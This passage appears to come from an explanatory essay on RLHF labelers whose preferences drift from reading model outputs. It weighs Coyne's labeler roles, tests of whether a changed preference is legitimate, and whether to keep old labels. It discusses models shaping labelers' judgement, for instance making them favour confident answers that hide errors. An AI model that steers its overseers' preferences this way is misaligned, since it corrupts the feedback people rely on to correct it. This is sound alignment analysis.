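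Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off. Developers may achieve very little if they make only changes that are acceptable by every standard, but the alternative is to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, and they may get that wrong. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a definitive answer exists, but they point out that people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

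Carroll and colleagues argue that ranking the totals, 8 for confident answers and 6 for plain ones, assumes that the labeler's scores at different times are on a common scale. Comparisons can't provide one, so a defender of real-time reward can't use the higher total to show that she is more satisfied with confident answers. Adding 2 points to both of her earlier scores would fit her labels equally well, but the totals would then be 12 for plain answers and 10 for confident ones, which reverses the recommendation.

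Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object to the caution of ParetoUD. They argue that any system people use will influence their preferences, so developers should govern that influence instead of trying to avoid it. They propose limits on how a policy may change a person, including one on conflict between layers of preference, which range from momentary wants to lasting values. If the labeler enjoys confident answers but still believes that a careful answer should admit doubt, her new taste conflicts with her values, and a policy that encouraged it could exceed the limit. Identifying this conflict gives a more useful diagnosis than a single score, but somebody still has to decide how much conflict is too much.

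### What the labeler is there to do

Carroll and colleagues ask how to serve a person whose preferences change. But a paid labeler usually judges answers meant for other people, so her own satisfaction may not be what matters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles for labelers.

Labelers can serve as an extension of the designers, applying the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, whose developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences as researchers. When choosing labelers, they counted it against applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. A labeler in this role who drifts is doing the job wrong, and the designers can overrule her however sincerely she holds her new view. But designers read the model's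 answers too. If they have drifted with her, she will pass every check against their current labels, and they will have to decide whether their earlier or current standard counts.

Labelers' judgments are evidence about things the designers don't know. Suppose a labeler is checking whether a dosage is right, and a confident tone now makes her overlook errors. Her judgments have become less reliable, and her preference for that tone is no reason to train the model towards it. But a year of practice could also have made her better at spotting errors, so the developers need to test her on answers they know to be right or wrong.

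Labelers can also provide evidence of what a community prefers. A labeler whose taste has changed along with the community's still represents the community. If her taste has changed only because she reads model answers all day, she no longer does, even though she reports her own taste accurately.

A representative group of labelers has some authority over how the model behaves, much as a legislature has over the law. A legislature may change its mind, so a later judgement can legitimately replace an earlier one. Coyne doubts that a single labeler has this authority, which comes from the group's random or representative selection and from the designers' consent. The group must also be independent of the designers. Coyne argues that designers undermine this independence when they select labelers for agreement or overrule them when they deviate. Reading the outputs of the company's own model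 for a year could also undermine it, though less visibly, because the model would influence the labelers' judgement.

Coyne recommends separate labeling processes for different qualities, so the labeler's new preferences for headings and for confidence can be judged separately. He mostly assigns style to extension, because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound, and factual accuracy to evidence. The designers could then accept her new taste for headings because they share it, and reject her preference for confidence wherever it makes her miss errors. For politically contested questions, such as whether a model should say who won a disputed election, he recommends authority.

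### Marks of a legitimate change

How a labeler's standard changed matters under the authority role, and whenever designers wonder whether she has noticed something they missed. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several signs that such a change is legitimate.

One possible standard is whether the labeler endorses the change on reflection. The developers could show her old and new choices side by side and ask which she stands by. Carroll and colleagues cite Paul and Sunstein, who hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The best argument for this standard is that people often can't appreciate a skill until they have it. Kanwal and Tran also judge a course of events by the person's final preferences. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs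 made their stated preferences more stable.

But a labeler who has come to trust confident prose may also trust a confident defence of it, so her endorsement may result from the change it is supposed to justify. Pettigrew, whom Carroll and colleagues also discuss, therefore requires people to approve of a nudge both before and after it. This protects the labeler from manipulation, but it also blocks some learning. If she thought in her first week that headings were a trick to make answers look better, she would not have approved of coming to like them, even if they do help readers.

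A labeler who knows that a year of reading confident answers has shaped her taste can discount the effect, take a break or refuse further exposure. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) gives weight to such abilities and distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from serving an informed commitment that the person can still revise.

People who are aware of an influence on their judgment may still fail to resist it. In the experiment by Levari and colleagues, people widened their idea of "blue" even after a warning. A change can also be legitimate when the person is unaware of what caused it. An editor may develop a good ear for prose over many years without noticing which books she learned it from.

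*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which tries to convince an audience for a given purpose, with philosophical inquiry, which it presents as the one general model of changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. If reasons changed a labeler's mind, other people can examine those reasons. For example, developers could time readers to test a claim that headings help them find a dose, or count errors to test a claim that confident answers are more often right.

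A labeler whose standard changed through mere exposure has nothing comparable to support the new one. Exposure can even make people content with whatever is available. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem about preferences that adapt to oppressive or addictive environments. Asking what the labeler would prefer if she were better informed doesn't solve this problem, because she could know all the facts and still have adapted preferences.

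Yet people sometimes learn from exposure what they can't learn from reasons. A dermatologist learns to recognise dangerous moles by seeing thousands of moles, and her judgments may be right long before she can explain them. Reasons can also mislead, since a fluent model can produce a plausible argument for almost any preference.

None of these marks works as a definition, but a labeler's reasons are the most useful to developers because developers can test them. Comparisons alone don't include reasons, so developers would have to ask for them. They could then show the labeler answers that don't differ in the advantage she names. For example, if she prefers confident answers because she thinks they are more accurate, developers can show her pairs in which both answers are equally accurate and tell her so. If she still prefers the confident one, accuracy wasn't her only reason.

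### Keeping, refreshing or retraining

Coyne's roles lead to different decisions about the labels and the labeler:

| Role | Which labels to use | What to do about the labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Those that match the designers' considered judgement, whatever their date | Retrain her with worked examples, or replace her |
| Evidence about facts | Those from the period when she did better on known answers | Show her the errors she missed, or ask experts instead |
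| Evidence about a community | Recent ones from people who still represent it | Recruit fresh labelers, since retraining her would not make her typical again |
| Authority | The group's latest judgement, if it formed that judgement independently | Don't train her towards the designers' view; rotate the members |

Which labels to keep also depends on what makes a change in the labeler's standards legitimate. If her later endorsement is enough, developers can collect new labels and drop the old ones. If both her earlier and later selves must approve, the safest labels are those on which her two standards agree. In this case, those labels might support better headings but not greater confidence. If her reasons matter most, developers should relabel the disputed pairs and record her explanations.

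Consistency checks can't determine which standard should count after a labeler has changed. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting answers from people who have no real preference, and improving the questions when wording drives the result. They treat judgements that stay the same over time and across wordings as likely to be genuine. A labeler who has fully drifted could pass all of these tests, because her new preference is genuine and stable, but the tests don't show whether she acquired it in an acceptable way.

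Keeping old labels by default also has a drawback. In the kidney study, models' predictions for participants with unstable preferences became less accurate over time. But discarding old labels would destroy the only record of what the labeler preferred before the model could influence her. Developers can avoid both problems by storing every label with its date and an anonymous identifier for the labeler. They can then leave the old labels out of training until they have decided whose judgement the labels are meant to represent.
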